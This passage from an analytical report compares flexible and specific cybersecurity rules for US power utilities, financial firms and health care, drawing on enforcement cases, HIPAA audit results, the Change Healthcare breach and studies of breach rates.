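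Fixed criteria therefore did not stop companies from making mistakes that happened to reduce their duties, but the criteria did make those mistakes easier to prove. An auditor can now add up the megawatts, whereas in 2009 an auditor had to dispute a company's whole approach to assessing risk.

The auditors also warned companies to check the work of contractors who handle compliance tasks for them, and to consider the compliance risks of cloud services. FERC audited only "several" companies that year and does not say how many had each problem, so its findings, like APRA's early results, show weak points but not a failure rate.

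### Paperwork and new technology

Utilities have long complained that the standards reward paperwork, and the enforcement record contains some good examples. According to White & Case, auditors recorded a violation against a company that had correctly concluded it had no critical assets, partly because a manager's name was typed on the empty list instead of signed in ink. MidAmerican, another utility, told FERC in 2013 that clerical compliance work was already diverting staff from the most important risks.

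The missing signature violated the original standard, which let companies choose their own methods, so the fixed criteria were not to blame. Flexible rules can also produce this kind of paperwork, because a regulator that can't easily judge whether a company's risk assessment is sound can still check whether someone signed it.

The complaint about new technology is stronger, but it too concerns more than the criteria for coverage. Until Version 5, most equipment counted as a critical cyber asset only if it used modern network protocols or accepted dial-up connections. One utility in White & Case's digest replaced older serial links with internet-style connections and failed to add the new network switches to its list of critical cyber assets. A utility that kept its old links would not have had to list such equipment, so it had a reason to put off modernising. Version 5 removed the blanket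 exemption for the older links.

A later dispute concerned virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. This can help a utility isolate its systems from each other and recover when hardware fails. But the standards were largely written for physical devices inside a fixed security perimeter, as Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains. A company that wanted to virtualise its systems had to fit them into definitions meant for separate physical machines.

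NERC asked FERC to approve 11 revised standards in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026 (*Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026). The new versions accommodate virtualisation without requiring it and put more weight on security objectives. Companies can adopt them early, but they become mandatory only in 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026), nearly four years after NERC's request.

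The revision reopened the argument over how much companies should decide for themselves. Since 2008, a company whose equipment could not meet a requirement had been able to apply for an exception. It had to justify the request, propose other protection and plan to end the exception eventually. NERC wanted to let companies determine for themselves that a system could not meet a requirement, choose an equally effective substitute, and document the decision for auditors. It said applications had fallen sharply and the change would save administrative work.

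FERC accepted that companies still needed exceptions but objected that NERC's version would end meaningful oversight. It ordered NERC to set criteria for using the exception, require companies to report each use, and send FERC an anonymised summary at least once a year. It did not require NERC to approve exceptions in advance. Utilities will again make the first judgement about their own equipment, but NERC will know when they use an exception, whereas before 2009 it did not know when they left substations off their lists.

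## US financial firms: flexible rules that were later made specific

In 2017 the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) adopted a rule that let each firm's risk assessment shape most of its security, and in 2023 it amended the rule to require specific controls. The amendment took away much of firms' choice about how to protect their systems, whereas power regulators had earlier taken away power companies' choice about what to protect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also moved from flexible to specific requirements in 2021 for financial businesses other than banks. Federal bank regulators moved away from specifics in 2025, when they withdrew a detailed questionnaire that banks had used to assess themselves.

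### A strict draft and a flexible rule

NYDFS supervises banks, insurers, mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other firms that hold a state financial licence. It was the first state agency to issue cybersecurity rules for financial companies, according to *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023) by SIFMA and BPI, trade associations for securities firms and large banks. The 2017 rule therefore replaced no existing state checklist, though the draft it replaced was close to one.

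The department published that draft in September 2016 and received more than 150 comments. Many firms and trade associations called its requirements too prescriptive. Some wanted guidance instead of a regulation, or the freedom to develop their own controls. In NYDFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, the department rejected both ideas but agreed to tie many duties to each firm's risk assessment. It described this as a clarification of what it had always intended, but a comparison of the two drafts, NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2016), shows that the December revision deleted about a quarter of the September text. The final rule took effect on 1 March 2017 and made few further substantive changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Cybersecurity Regulations* (2017).

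The table compares five duties in the draft, the 2017 rule and the 2023 amendments. "Nonpublic information" means customers' personal data and sensitive business records.

| Duty | Draft of September 2016 | Rule of 2017 | Amendments of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | All access from outside the firm's network, and privileged access to databases of nonpublic information | All access from outside, unless the security chief approves an equivalent; elsewhere, "effective controls" that fit the risk assessment | All access to any system, unless the security chief approves an equivalent |
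| Encryption | All nonpublic information; substitutes allowed for one year in transit and five years in storage | Controls "including encryption", based on the risk assessment; substitutes allowed wherever encryption is infeasible | All nonpublic information in storage or crossing outside networks; substitutes allowed only in storage |
| Attempts to break in (penetration tests) | Every year | Every year, unless the firm has effective continuous monitoring | Every year, from inside and outside the network |
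| Risk assessment | Every year | "Periodic" | Every year, and after any material change in risk |
| List of systems | Not mentioned | A topic for the firm's security policy, where applicable | A complete inventory, with details such as each asset's owner, location and sensitivity |

Under the 2017 rule, a firm assessed its risks against its own written criteria and designed its security programme around the results. The assessment determined what the firm tested, which staff could see sensitive data, what it required of suppliers and where it used encryption.

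Suppose a mortgage lender keeps ten years of old loan applications on an internal server. The September draft would have required the lender to encrypt them. Under the 2017 rule, the lender had to assess how likely a theft was and how much harm it would do, then protect the files accordingly if it rated the risk high. If it forgot that the server existed, it could comply with its own assessment and still leave customers' tax records readable to anyone who broke in.

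NYDFS tried to limit this freedom. In its reply to the comments, it warned that the risk assessment did not permit "a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses". But NYDFS still asked firms in the revised text to describe how they would mitigate or accept each risk. It is hard to see how a firm could decide to accept a risk without some idea of what reducing it would cost.

### A signature every year

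The rule also let each firm be the first to judge whether it complied. Once a year, the chair of the board or a senior officer signed a one-page certificate stating that they had reviewed whatever documents and opinions were necessary and that, to the best of their knowledge, the firm's programme complied with the rule. The firm sent the certificate to the department and kept the evidence for five years in case an examiner asked for it.

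Some commenters wanted NYDFS to drop the certificate because it would cost money and divert staff. NYDFS kept it, calling the process "essential to good corporate governance". A named person who signs for the whole programme has a reason to ask questions before signing.

However, the form had no space for partial compliance, so a company halfway through installing multi-factor authentication could not report that on its certificate. A firm that found a serious gap had to document the gap and its repair plans, but it kept those documents in its own files. Some of the incorrect certificates that followed may therefore have been mistakes or wishful readings of the rule, not lies.

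### What investigators found behind the certificates

EyeMed, a vision insurance company, certified compliance for every year from 2018 to 2021. On 1 July 2020, an attacker got into one of its mailboxes, which held more than six years of consumers' data, including health data about children. The mailbox had a weak password shared by nine employees and no second authentication factor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Department of Financial Services' EyeMed Settlement Emphasizes Risk Assessments* (2022). EyeMed paid $4.5 million in the settlement.

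EyeMed had paid outsiders to audit its IT controls and had reviewed its business risks, but NYDFS found that this work was not the risk assessment the rule required. According to *New York Department of Financial Services settles charges against EyeMed* (2022), an adequate assessment could have identified both the shared access and the needless store of old emails. The department concluded that all four certificates were improper.

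Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, moved its email to Microsoft's Office 365 in 2021 and did not require a second factor for web logins. An attacker gained access to a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails containing personal and health information about tens of thousands of people. The company had no policy for deleting such emails, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways From the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. It also reported the breach to NYDFS more than four months after the 72-hour reporting period should have started, and it had wrongly certified compliance for 2018 to 2021, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $2 million. The email move cannot explain why the certifications for the years before 2021 were wrong, but the missing deletion policy might.

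National Securities, a licensed insurance business, paid $3 million in April 2021. It had not properly set up multi-factor authentication, reported two incidents to other regulators but not to NYDFS, and falsely certified compliance for 2018, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Two life insurers paid $1.8 million the same year after phishing attacks (emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords) on employees' accounts. They too had certified compliance for 2018 before fully installing multi-factor authentication, according to Nixon Peabody's *NYDFS agrees to $1.8 million data breach settlement with two life insurers* (2021).

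All four cases involved missing multi-factor authentication, the control that the 2017 rule spelled out most clearly. Firms had to use it for access from outside unless their security chief approved an equivalent in writing. The cases are therefore better evidence about self-certification than about whether flexible rules fail, because executives signed for a specific control that their companies had not fully installed.

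Even the multi-factor authentication requirement was unclear in scope. The 2017 rule applied it to a firm's "internal networks", which may or may not include email that a supplier hosts in the cloud. BCLP's *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) argues that the interpretation behind the National Securities penalty was not evident from the rule's plain text. The Healthplex case confirms that the department applied the requirement to web access to Office 365. At least before 2021, a company could have read the rule more narrowly and signed the certificate in good faith.

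The department usually discovered that a certificate was wrong through a breach or a routine examination. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, even filed its certificate for 2019 while examiners were reviewing its compliance, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Such cases don't show how many certificates are wrong, because investigators look into firms that suffer breaches and may never contact firms that have the same gaps but haven't been breached. To estimate the true rate, NYDFS would have to examine a random sample of firms and publish the results.

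### The 2023 amendments

NYDFS began consulting on changes in July 2022 and finalized them in November 2023. In an announcement that the blogger Dissent reposted in *NY* (2022), it said it was responding to increasingly sophisticated technologies and threats. It also argued that firms could now use additional controls at a reasonable cost, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023). Both reasons imply that some controls had become so cheap and necessary that a firm no longer needed a risk assessment to decide whether to have them. Neither implies that the flexible rule had failed.

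NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) added duties beyond those in the table. Firms must scan their systems automatically for weaknesses, review every user's access at least once a year, and test each year whether they can restore important data from backups. The largest firms, which the rule calls Class A companies, must also arrange independent audits, monitor privileged accounts, block commonly used passwords, and install software that detects intruders on individual computers. A firm is in Class A if its own revenue plus its affiliates' New York revenue is at least $20 million a year, and the firm and all its affiliates together have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

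The deadlines were spread over two years. The encryption and board oversight requirements took effect in November 2024. Automated scanning and the tighter access rules followed in May 2025. The last requirements, for wider multi-factor authentication and a complete inventory, took effect on 1 November 2025. The department allowed extra time for them because of their cost and burden, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025).

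The 2017 rule gave "text message on a mobile phone" as an example of a second factor. The department removed the example in 2023, which supports Michael Daniel's warning that named controls age quickly. The example did less harm than a requirement would have, because it never obliged anyone to use text messages, but the department took six years to remove it.

The strongest objection from the trade associations SIFMA and BPI was that NYDFS's amendments would require firms to do more thorough risk assessments while leaving them fewer decisions to base on the results. The associations also thought the inventory requirement was too detailed to last, and argued that fixed yearly reviews would take staff away from more urgent problems. They wanted firms to be able to replace a named control with any "effective" alternative, whereas the draft often required the alternative to be about as secure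 or more secure.

Their letter addressed the November 2022 draft, and the department later conceded several points. It let large firms use internal auditors who were free from management's influence, and it dropped a plan to make those firms hire outside experts for a risk assessment every three years. But it made the rule on multi-factor authentication stricter. The draft had still tied part of the requirement to the risk assessment, but the final text covers every user of every system.

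The amendments also improved the certificate. A firm must now either certify that it "materially complied" during the year or file an acknowledgement that it did not, listing each section it failed to meet and when it will fix the problem. The chief executive and the security chief both sign, and they must have enough documentation to prove what they say. SIFMA and BPI had objected that chief executives are often too far from the security programme to certify it, but that distance is also a good reason to require their signatures, because it makes them ask about the programme.

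Firms have had only one round of certificates since the last deadline. Those certificates were due in April 2026 and covered 2025 (InsureReinsure, 2026), so they included only two months of the wider authentication duty. The certificates due in April 2027 will be the first to cover it for a full year.

Penalties have lagged further behind. In November 2026 the mortgage company Mr. Cooper agreed to pay $4.75 million over a 2023 breach. Attackers had obtained temporary passwords by phoning its help desk and pretending to be employees. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) reports that the company had not met the authentication requirement and had gone almost four years without completing a comprehensive risk assessment. The breach exposed data on 14.7 million current and former customers, so the penalty was about 32 cents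 per person.

Rocket Mortgage, which has since bought Mr. Cooper, paid $2 million at the same time over break-ins to employees' email between 2019 and 2021. In three of the six cases, a software migration had left a way to log in without a second factor. In the other three, the second factor worked as designed, but employees approved the attackers' login requests, according to LaMantia (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*. A rule requiring multi-factor authentication without specifying the type would have prevented at most half of these break-ins. Preventing the others would have required a second factor that users cannot approve by mistake, or better training.

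The amended rule still relies on risk assessments for dangers not listed in advance. NYDFS has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. It didn't need to amend the rule to do this, because firms must already reassess their risks whenever a change in technology materially affects them.

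### The FTC's Safeguards Rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that bank regulators do not supervise, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. From 2003 it required each one to run a written security programme suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The business had to put someone in charge, assess its risks, oversee its suppliers, and choose and test safeguards, which the rule did not name.

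In October 2021 the FTC's commissioners voted three to two to require specific security measures. Businesses now have to encrypt customers' information and use multi-factor authentication for anyone who enters their information systems, unless the person in charge of security approves an equivalent in writing. They must also test their defences regularly and report to their board at least once a year. The FTC exempted businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some of the paperwork and testing. It also postponed the main deadline by six months, to June 2023, partly because qualified security staff were in short supply.

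The majority argued that large breaches had shown the need for stronger protection and that clearer instructions would help businesses. It considered the new rule flexible enough because a business could still choose which products to buy and how to fit them to its own systems.

Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented. They saw no good evidence that the old rule was inadequate or that the new requirements would reduce breaches. They feared that businesses would spend limited money on meeting a list of requirements instead of on their own greatest risks, and that the expense would be hardest on small companies and new competitors. Their complaint about evidence was fair, because the FTC had drawn heavily on New York's rule, which had been in force for only two years when the FTC proposed the changes, and nobody had measured its effect on breaches.

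The two agencies kept borrowing from each other. New York's 2023 requirement for multi-factor authentication whenever any individual accesses any system closely follows the FTC's 2021 wording. The FTC based its 2023 breach-reporting standards primarily on New York's, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Financial Regulator Rolls Out Updated Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for requiring specific controls than two independent decisions would be.

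The best-known cost estimate came from the National Automobile Dealers Association, which opposed the change. It told the FTC that the draft rule would cost an average dealership about $294,000 at the start and $277,000 a year afterwards. The FTC thought such industry estimates were too high, partly because the old rule already required some of the work. Since the association's figures are an opponent's forecast for a draft, they give at best an upper limit. But a small dealership has no security department to take on new duties, and even a quarter of the yearly figure would be close to $70,000.

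### Bank regulators retire a common yardstick

The Cybersecurity Assessment Tool was a questionnaire that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of federal and state bank regulators, published in 2015. A bank first rated how much risk it carried because of its size, technology and services. It then worked through almost 500 statements about its security, such as that it kept an inventory of its equipment. The answers placed it on a five-step scale from "baseline" to "innovative" in each of five areas. To reach a step, the bank had to confirm every statement at that step and below.

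A small bank with a simple website might score "baseline" throughout, which suits its low risk. If it then launches a mobile payment service, its risk rating goes up and its directors can see from the tool that "baseline" is probably no longer enough, but the bank still decides what to do.

The tool was voluntary, but some examiners used it in their inspections, which gave banks a reason to fill it in. In August 2024 the council announced that it would withdraw the tool, and it did so on 31 August 2025. In the announcement, it said the tool's controls were still sound but newer resources had appeared, and it chose not to update the questionnaire, which it had last revised in 2017. It pointed banks to general frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other bodies, without endorsing any of them.

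This was a much smaller step than New York's because banks' legal duties did not change. Banks became free to choose the scale on which they measure themselves, which left regulators without a common scale and may make it harder to compare banks.

The retirement continues an older trend in bank supervision. Healey points out that the 2003 requirement for major financial firms to recover within two hours of a disruption had given way by 2020 to a letter asking boards to set their own tolerance for disruption. He thinks broad principles suit finance because financial firms have experienced security teams and close supervision. This description fits large banks better than the companies in New York's enforcement cases, which include an insurance agent and, in Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*, a money services business hit by ransomware. Regulators may have moved in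 opposite directions partly because they dealt with different kinds of firm.

Any effect of the tool's retirement on security will be hard to detect. Since May 2022, banks have had to report serious incidents to their federal regulator within 36 hours, and the definition of those incidents stayed the same after the tool was withdrawn. But banks had a year's notice to switch to another framework, some had never used the tool, and others can keep using their old copies. A change in the number of incidents after August 2025 could also easily have other causes.

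### Incident notices and compliance costs

Incident notices to NYDFS do not allow a sound before-and-after comparison either. Firms did not have to report incidents under this rule until 2017, so there is no baseline for the flexible version. The reporting duty also changed in December 2023, when the department added any ransomware in a material part of a firm's systems and stated explicitly that firms must report incidents at affiliates and suppliers that affect them.

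The older notices were also incomplete. NYDFS learned of Rocket's email break-ins only when its examiners visited in October 2021. LaMantia counts six unreported incidents, while Insurance Journal counts seven late reports, some more than a year after discovery. National Securities and Healthplex had also reported late or not at all. Tougher enforcement could therefore raise the official count even if the number of incidents did not rise.

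Costs are also hard to compare. When firms complained in 2016 that certification would be expensive, NYDFS answered that the requirement created no unnecessary burden, but gave no figure. The car dealers' estimate is a prediction of spending under a draft rule. Only a few firms paid penalties for breaking the rules, and those amounts don't measure what other firms spent on compliance.

New York's size thresholds offer a more promising test than the dates do. Among firms without affiliates that take in between $20 million and $1 billion a year, only those with more than 2,000 employees have had to block common passwords and install intruder-detection software since May 2025. If NYDFS released incident figures for firms just above and just below 2,000 employees, researchers could compare them over the same months and under the same reporting duty. There may be too few of these firms to detect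 anything but a large effect, and some of the smaller ones will have installed the same controls voluntarily.

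## US health care: two decades of a flexible rule with public breach records

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has kept a flexible rule for more than twenty years, while New York kept its own for six before requiring specific controls. HHS published the Security Rule in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and last revised it in 2013. Because the rule was flexible from the start, it can't show what happens when a regulator abandons a checklist, but it does show what happens to a flexible rule over time. US law also requires HHS to publish a list of reported health-data breaches that affect 500 or more people, while the TSA, APRA and NYDFS publish nothing comparable.

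### Required and addressable safeguards

The rule protects electronic data about identifiable patients. It applies to what HIPAA calls covered entities (health care providers, health insurers and the clearinghouses that process their data) and to business associates, the suppliers that handle patient data for them. A doctor working alone and a national insurer follow the same text, which requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards.

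Some safeguards are "required", so every organisation must have them. One is a risk analysis, an accurate and thorough assessment of the dangers to all the electronic patient data the organisation holds. Other safeguards, such as encryption, are "addressable", which does not mean optional. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), an organisation must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, and must use it if so. If not, it must document why, and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

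A hypothetical hospital has 400 laptops and an old archive of scans. It has to encrypt the laptops, because their operating system includes encryption and a thief could otherwise read patients' records. The archive's software cannot encrypt stored files, and replacing it would cost $2 million. The hospital could record that reason for not encrypting the archive, move the archive to a separate part of its network and restrict who can log in. If no alternative were reasonable, the hospital could record why and leave the archive as it was.

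The rule's flexible wording let HHS expect more encryption over time without an amendment. HHS now says that most software has encryption built in and that affordable products can fill the gaps, so organisations should already be encrypting patient data in most circumstances. But a hospital that decided against encryption in 2005 and never reviewed that decision might not notice that its reasons no longer applied. HHS would see the record of that decision only if it investigated or audited the hospital.

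### The audits of 2016 and 2017

Congress told HHS in 2009 to audit organisations' compliance periodically. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, ran pilot audits in 2011 and 2012 and a second round in 2016 and 2017. HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) summarises the second-round audits of 166 covered entities and 41 business associates.

OCR grouped covered entities by characteristics such as type, size and location, then drew names at random from each group. It randomly assigned 63 of the 166 to a security audit and the other 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notices. OCR chose the 41 business associates at random from the suppliers that the covered entities listed, and audited the security of all of them.

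These were desk audits. An organisation had ten business days to send in its policies and evidence that it followed them, and OCR scored its compliance with each duty from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant full compliance, 2 meant the organisation substantially met the criteria, 3 meant an inadequate attempt, 4 meant negligible effort, and 5 meant no evidence of a serious attempt.

Of the 63 covered entities, none scored 1 for their risk analysis, only nine (14 percent) scored 2, and 13 scored 5. Business associates did about as badly, with seven of 41 scoring 1 or 2. Both groups did worse on risk management, the duty to reduce those risks to a reasonable level, which 94 percent of covered entities and 88 percent of business associates failed.

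APRA and NYDFS have never published failure rates like these, which come from a random sample rather than from firms that had suffered a breach. Sixty-three is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a result this low. But the results mostly describe small organisations. Of the 150 health care providers in the whole audit, 83 were medical practitioners, 27 were pharmacies and only 25 were hospitals.

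Some organisations may have analysed their risks and sent the wrong papers. Of the 56 that responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request for documents. But some of the papers suggest that no analysis had been done. One organisation sent a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent a supplier's template manual with no sign that anyone had adapted it, and some assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. The pilot audits, which included visits to organisations, had found the same weakness.

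This failure undermines the addressable category. A hospital cannot sensibly decide that encrypting its archive is unreasonable without assessing what would happen if someone stole it. Most of the audited organisations could not show that they had a sound basis for such choices.

The audits also covered more specific duties, which allows a rough comparison within a single programme.

| Duty of covered entities | Share scoring 1 or 2 |
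|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently on the website | 73% |
| Tell patients about a breach within 60 days | 71% |
| Put the required statements in the privacy notice | 35% |
| Put the required details in letters about a breach | 28% |
| Analyse security risks | 14% |
| Give patients access to their records correctly | 11% |
| Reduce security risks to a reasonable level | 6% |

The two duties that organisations met most often were simple and easy to check, and that simplicity may have mattered as much as precise wording. Precise wording did not secure compliance by itself. Most organisations left required statements out of their privacy notices, even though HHS offered a model notice to copy. The duty to give patients their records comes with a 30-day deadline and detailed conditions, yet organisations did no better at it than at the open-ended risk analysis.

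### What the audits left out

In November 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* found that OCR had checked only eight of the 180 requirements in its audit protocol. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative. OCR's audits examined no technical or physical safeguards, so the results do not show how many organisations encrypted their laptops or controlled who could log in.

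OCR had planned to follow the desk audits with a smaller set of thorough on-site audits. It had not carried them out by June 2024, and it had started no new audits since 2017, which it blamed on a lack of money. It had identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, one of them about security.

OCR rejected the recommendation that it ensure audited organisations correct their deficiencies promptly. It argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan, and that compulsory corrections could discourage participation in audits, which it treated as voluntary. The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that organisations that pay a penalty must still comply. OCR did agree to set criteria for follow-up reviews, and said it planned more audits later that year.

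Most organisations therefore had almost no chance of a federal auditor reading their reasoning about an addressable safeguard. British regulators and APRA had firms' choices assessed more regularly.

### From lost laptops to ransomware

Organisations reported 64,592 breaches to OCR in 2022, affecting 42 million people. About 99 percent affected fewer than 500 people each. Between 2016 and 2022, breaches of that size rose by 10 percent and larger ones by 87 percent.

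The causes of large breaches also changed. In HHS's first reports to Congress on breaches, covering 2009 and 2010, the most common cause was theft, often of a laptop or another portable device. By October 2023, hacking accounted for 77 percent of that year's large breaches, according to OCR figures quoted by the inspector general. Large breaches involving hacking had risen by 239 percent in four years, and those involving ransomware by 278 percent.

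Encryption probably contributed to the shift. An organisation has to report only breaches of "unsecured" data, so a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop usually has nothing to report. This gives hospitals a reason to encrypt apart from the Security Rule. It also kept some thefts out of the record, so reported thefts could have fallen even if thieves stole as many laptops as before. Encryption does much less against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, because the system decrypts files for anyone logged in as that employee.

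The number of people affected is a less steady measure than the number of breaches, because one very large breach can outweigh hundreds of others. Official totals for the same year also differ. OCR counted more than 88 million people affected by large breaches by late October 2023 and called this a 60 percent increase on the year before. That implies about 55 million for 2022, but OCR reported 42 million to Congress.

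### Change Healthcare

In February 2024 attackers used ransomware against Change Healthcare, a company owned by UnitedHealth that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. The attack caused the largest health-data breach in US history, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), and affected about 190 million people by the company's later estimate. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble submitting claims and getting paid.

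UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate Finance Committee in May 2024 that the attackers had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

The Security Rule requires organisations to verify the identity of people who log in, but it does not mention multi-factor authentication. A company could go without it and not automatically break the rule, and HHS would have to show that the omission was unreasonable given the company's risks. New York's 2017 rule for financial companies specified multi-factor authentication for access from outside a company's network.

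Still, a federal requirement might not have prevented the attack unless it had made somebody check the portal. Witty said that UnitedHealth's own policy required multi-factor authentication on systems facing the internet, and that this one did not have it. UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022 and was still upgrading Change's technology. It had already decided that the control was necessary but had failed to install it everywhere, much like the New York firms whose executives certified compliance too early.

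### Why the rise does not count against flexibility

Large breaches multiplied under the flexible rule, but its flexibility did not necessarily cause the increase. The rule's text did not change between 2016 and 2022, so a change in the rule cannot explain it. Ransomware, however, became easier to use and more profitable, and it drew criminals to organisations that must keep operating. Victims also learn of a ransomware attack when the attackers demand money, whereas a quiet theft of records may go unnoticed and never reach the public list.

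The rule could still have made the damage worse by letting organisations keep outdated defences while attacks improved, and the audit results are consistent with this. But the Security Rule applies to the whole sector, so there is no similar group of American hospitals under a federal checklist for comparison. Academics have used the breach records to compare hospitals in other ways.

A better test would be to examine the control that failed in each breach. If organisations had often documented that control as unreasonable, the addressable category would be partly to blame. If they had never assessed it, or had meant to install it and hadn't, the problem would be compliance. The public list gives the type of breach and the number of people affected, but not the organisation's reasoning.

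### The 2025 proposal

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before President Biden left office, HHS published a proposal to end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards, with limited exceptions. Organisations would have to encrypt patient data, use multi-factor authentication and segment their networks. They would also have to run penetration tests and test their incident response plans every year, and get verification of their suppliers' technical safeguards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

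The proposal would also make the risk analysis more specific by requiring organisations to list their technology and map how patient data moves through it. HHS argues that a thorough analysis already requires both steps, although the current text mentions neither. The hospital in the earlier example could no longer justify leaving its archive unencrypted by citing the cost, unless it qualified for an exception.

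HHS estimated that the changes would cost the industry $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, according to The HIPAA Journal. That is $33 billion over five years, yet HHS also maintains that most existing obligations would not change substantially. Both statements can be true only if many organisations are not doing what HHS thinks the rule already requires, in which case part of the $33 billion is the overdue cost of complying with the old rule.

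Like the British government in 2022, HHS calculated what its new rule would have to achieve to cover its cost. The rule would have to reduce the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 percent. HHS did not forecast how many breaches the rule would prevent.

The share of affected people the rule must spare to break even depends heavily on the year. If each affected person represents $500 of harm, a figure chosen here for illustration, the rule must spare about 13 million people a year to cover its average annual cost of $6.6 billion. That is 31 percent of the people affected in 2022, but only 7 percent of those affected by the Change Healthcare attack alone. The economic case therefore depends largely on whether the rule would stop a rare, enormous breach, which the break-even calculation cannot determine.

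OCR received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In December 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospitals' technology chiefs, and more than 100 hospital systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. They objected to its cost, its timetable, and its conflict with the Trump administration's policy of reducing regulation. Critics also warned that complying would take money from patient care, especially at small and rural providers with very thin margins.

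The complaint about timing is strong. Organisations would have 240 days from publication of the final rule to comply with most of it, whereas New York gave financial firms two years for its most burdensome requirements. HHS justified the short deadline by saying the changes mostly clarify existing duties, but the audits suggest that many small practices would be starting almost from nothing.

Makers of health-records software raised a different problem. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", but it does not name the standards or the sources. Although the rule was meant to be more specific, HHS left this wording open so that it would not go out of date. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that organisations would have to guess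 what compliance means. The association wants HHS to name a joint government and industry programme as the authority, but the programme's main publications date from 2023, so this would work only if HHS kept them up to date.

### A long-term action

HHS had planned to publish the final rule in May 2026 but moved the target to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, explains that this category is for rules on which an agency expects no action within 12 months. The new date is not binding, so HHS could publish the rule earlier or later.

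Lawyers who follow the rule expect HHS to soften it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks a materially revised rule is the most likely outcome and adoption of the original text the least likely. Its second scenario combined the security changes with changes to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule, but HHS issued the privacy changes on their own in November 2026. Those changes took almost six years to go from proposal to final rule (Alder 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At that pace, the security changes would arrive in late 2030.

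Congress could act first. In September 2026, Democratic senators reintroduced a bill that would replace voluntary standards with stricter enforcement and give hospitals $1.3 billion to improve their security (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*). The money would address part of the hospitals' objection, but it is only about a seventh of what HHS expects its own proposal to cost the whole industry in the first year.

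The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. The current Security Rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, and encryption remains addressable.

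## Studies that compare breach rates under different rules

The British review could not measure how many incidents the regulations had prevented, and official records from the other five regimes are not enough to determine this either. Academic researchers have tried to answer the question with statistics. Several have studied American hospitals, because hospitals must disclose breaches and an industry database lists the security technology they use.

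### Thaw's case for combining flexible and specific rules

Thaw asked whether flexible rules, specific rules or a combination of the two prevented the most breaches. He classed HIPAA and the federal rules for financial firms as flexible because they let each firm write its own security plan. He classed state breach-notification laws, which make firms tell people when someone gains access to their data, as specific. These laws generally exempt encrypted data, so Thaw argues that they work as an order to encrypt, even though they do not order firms to install anything.

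California's notification law took effect in 2003, and most states had a similar law by 2010. Health and finance firms then had to follow both kinds of rule, while firms in most other sectors had to follow only the notification laws.

Thaw took 2,107 American breaches between 2000 and 2010 from a public database that relied mainly on news reports and public information requests. Few breaches appeared before mid-2004. The number then rose until about mid-2008 and fell afterwards. Thaw attributed the rise to firms learning that they had to report breaches. He assumed that by mid-2008 they were reporting everything they should, so any later fall would come mainly from better security. He fitted a straight line to each group's monthly count up to the end of 2010.

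The last three rows of the table follow from his published lines, if he numbered the months from January 2000.

| | Health and finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in the data, 2000–2010 | 810 | 1,297 |
| Monthly fall in the count after mid-2008 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Breaches a month at the start of the line | 14 | 27 |
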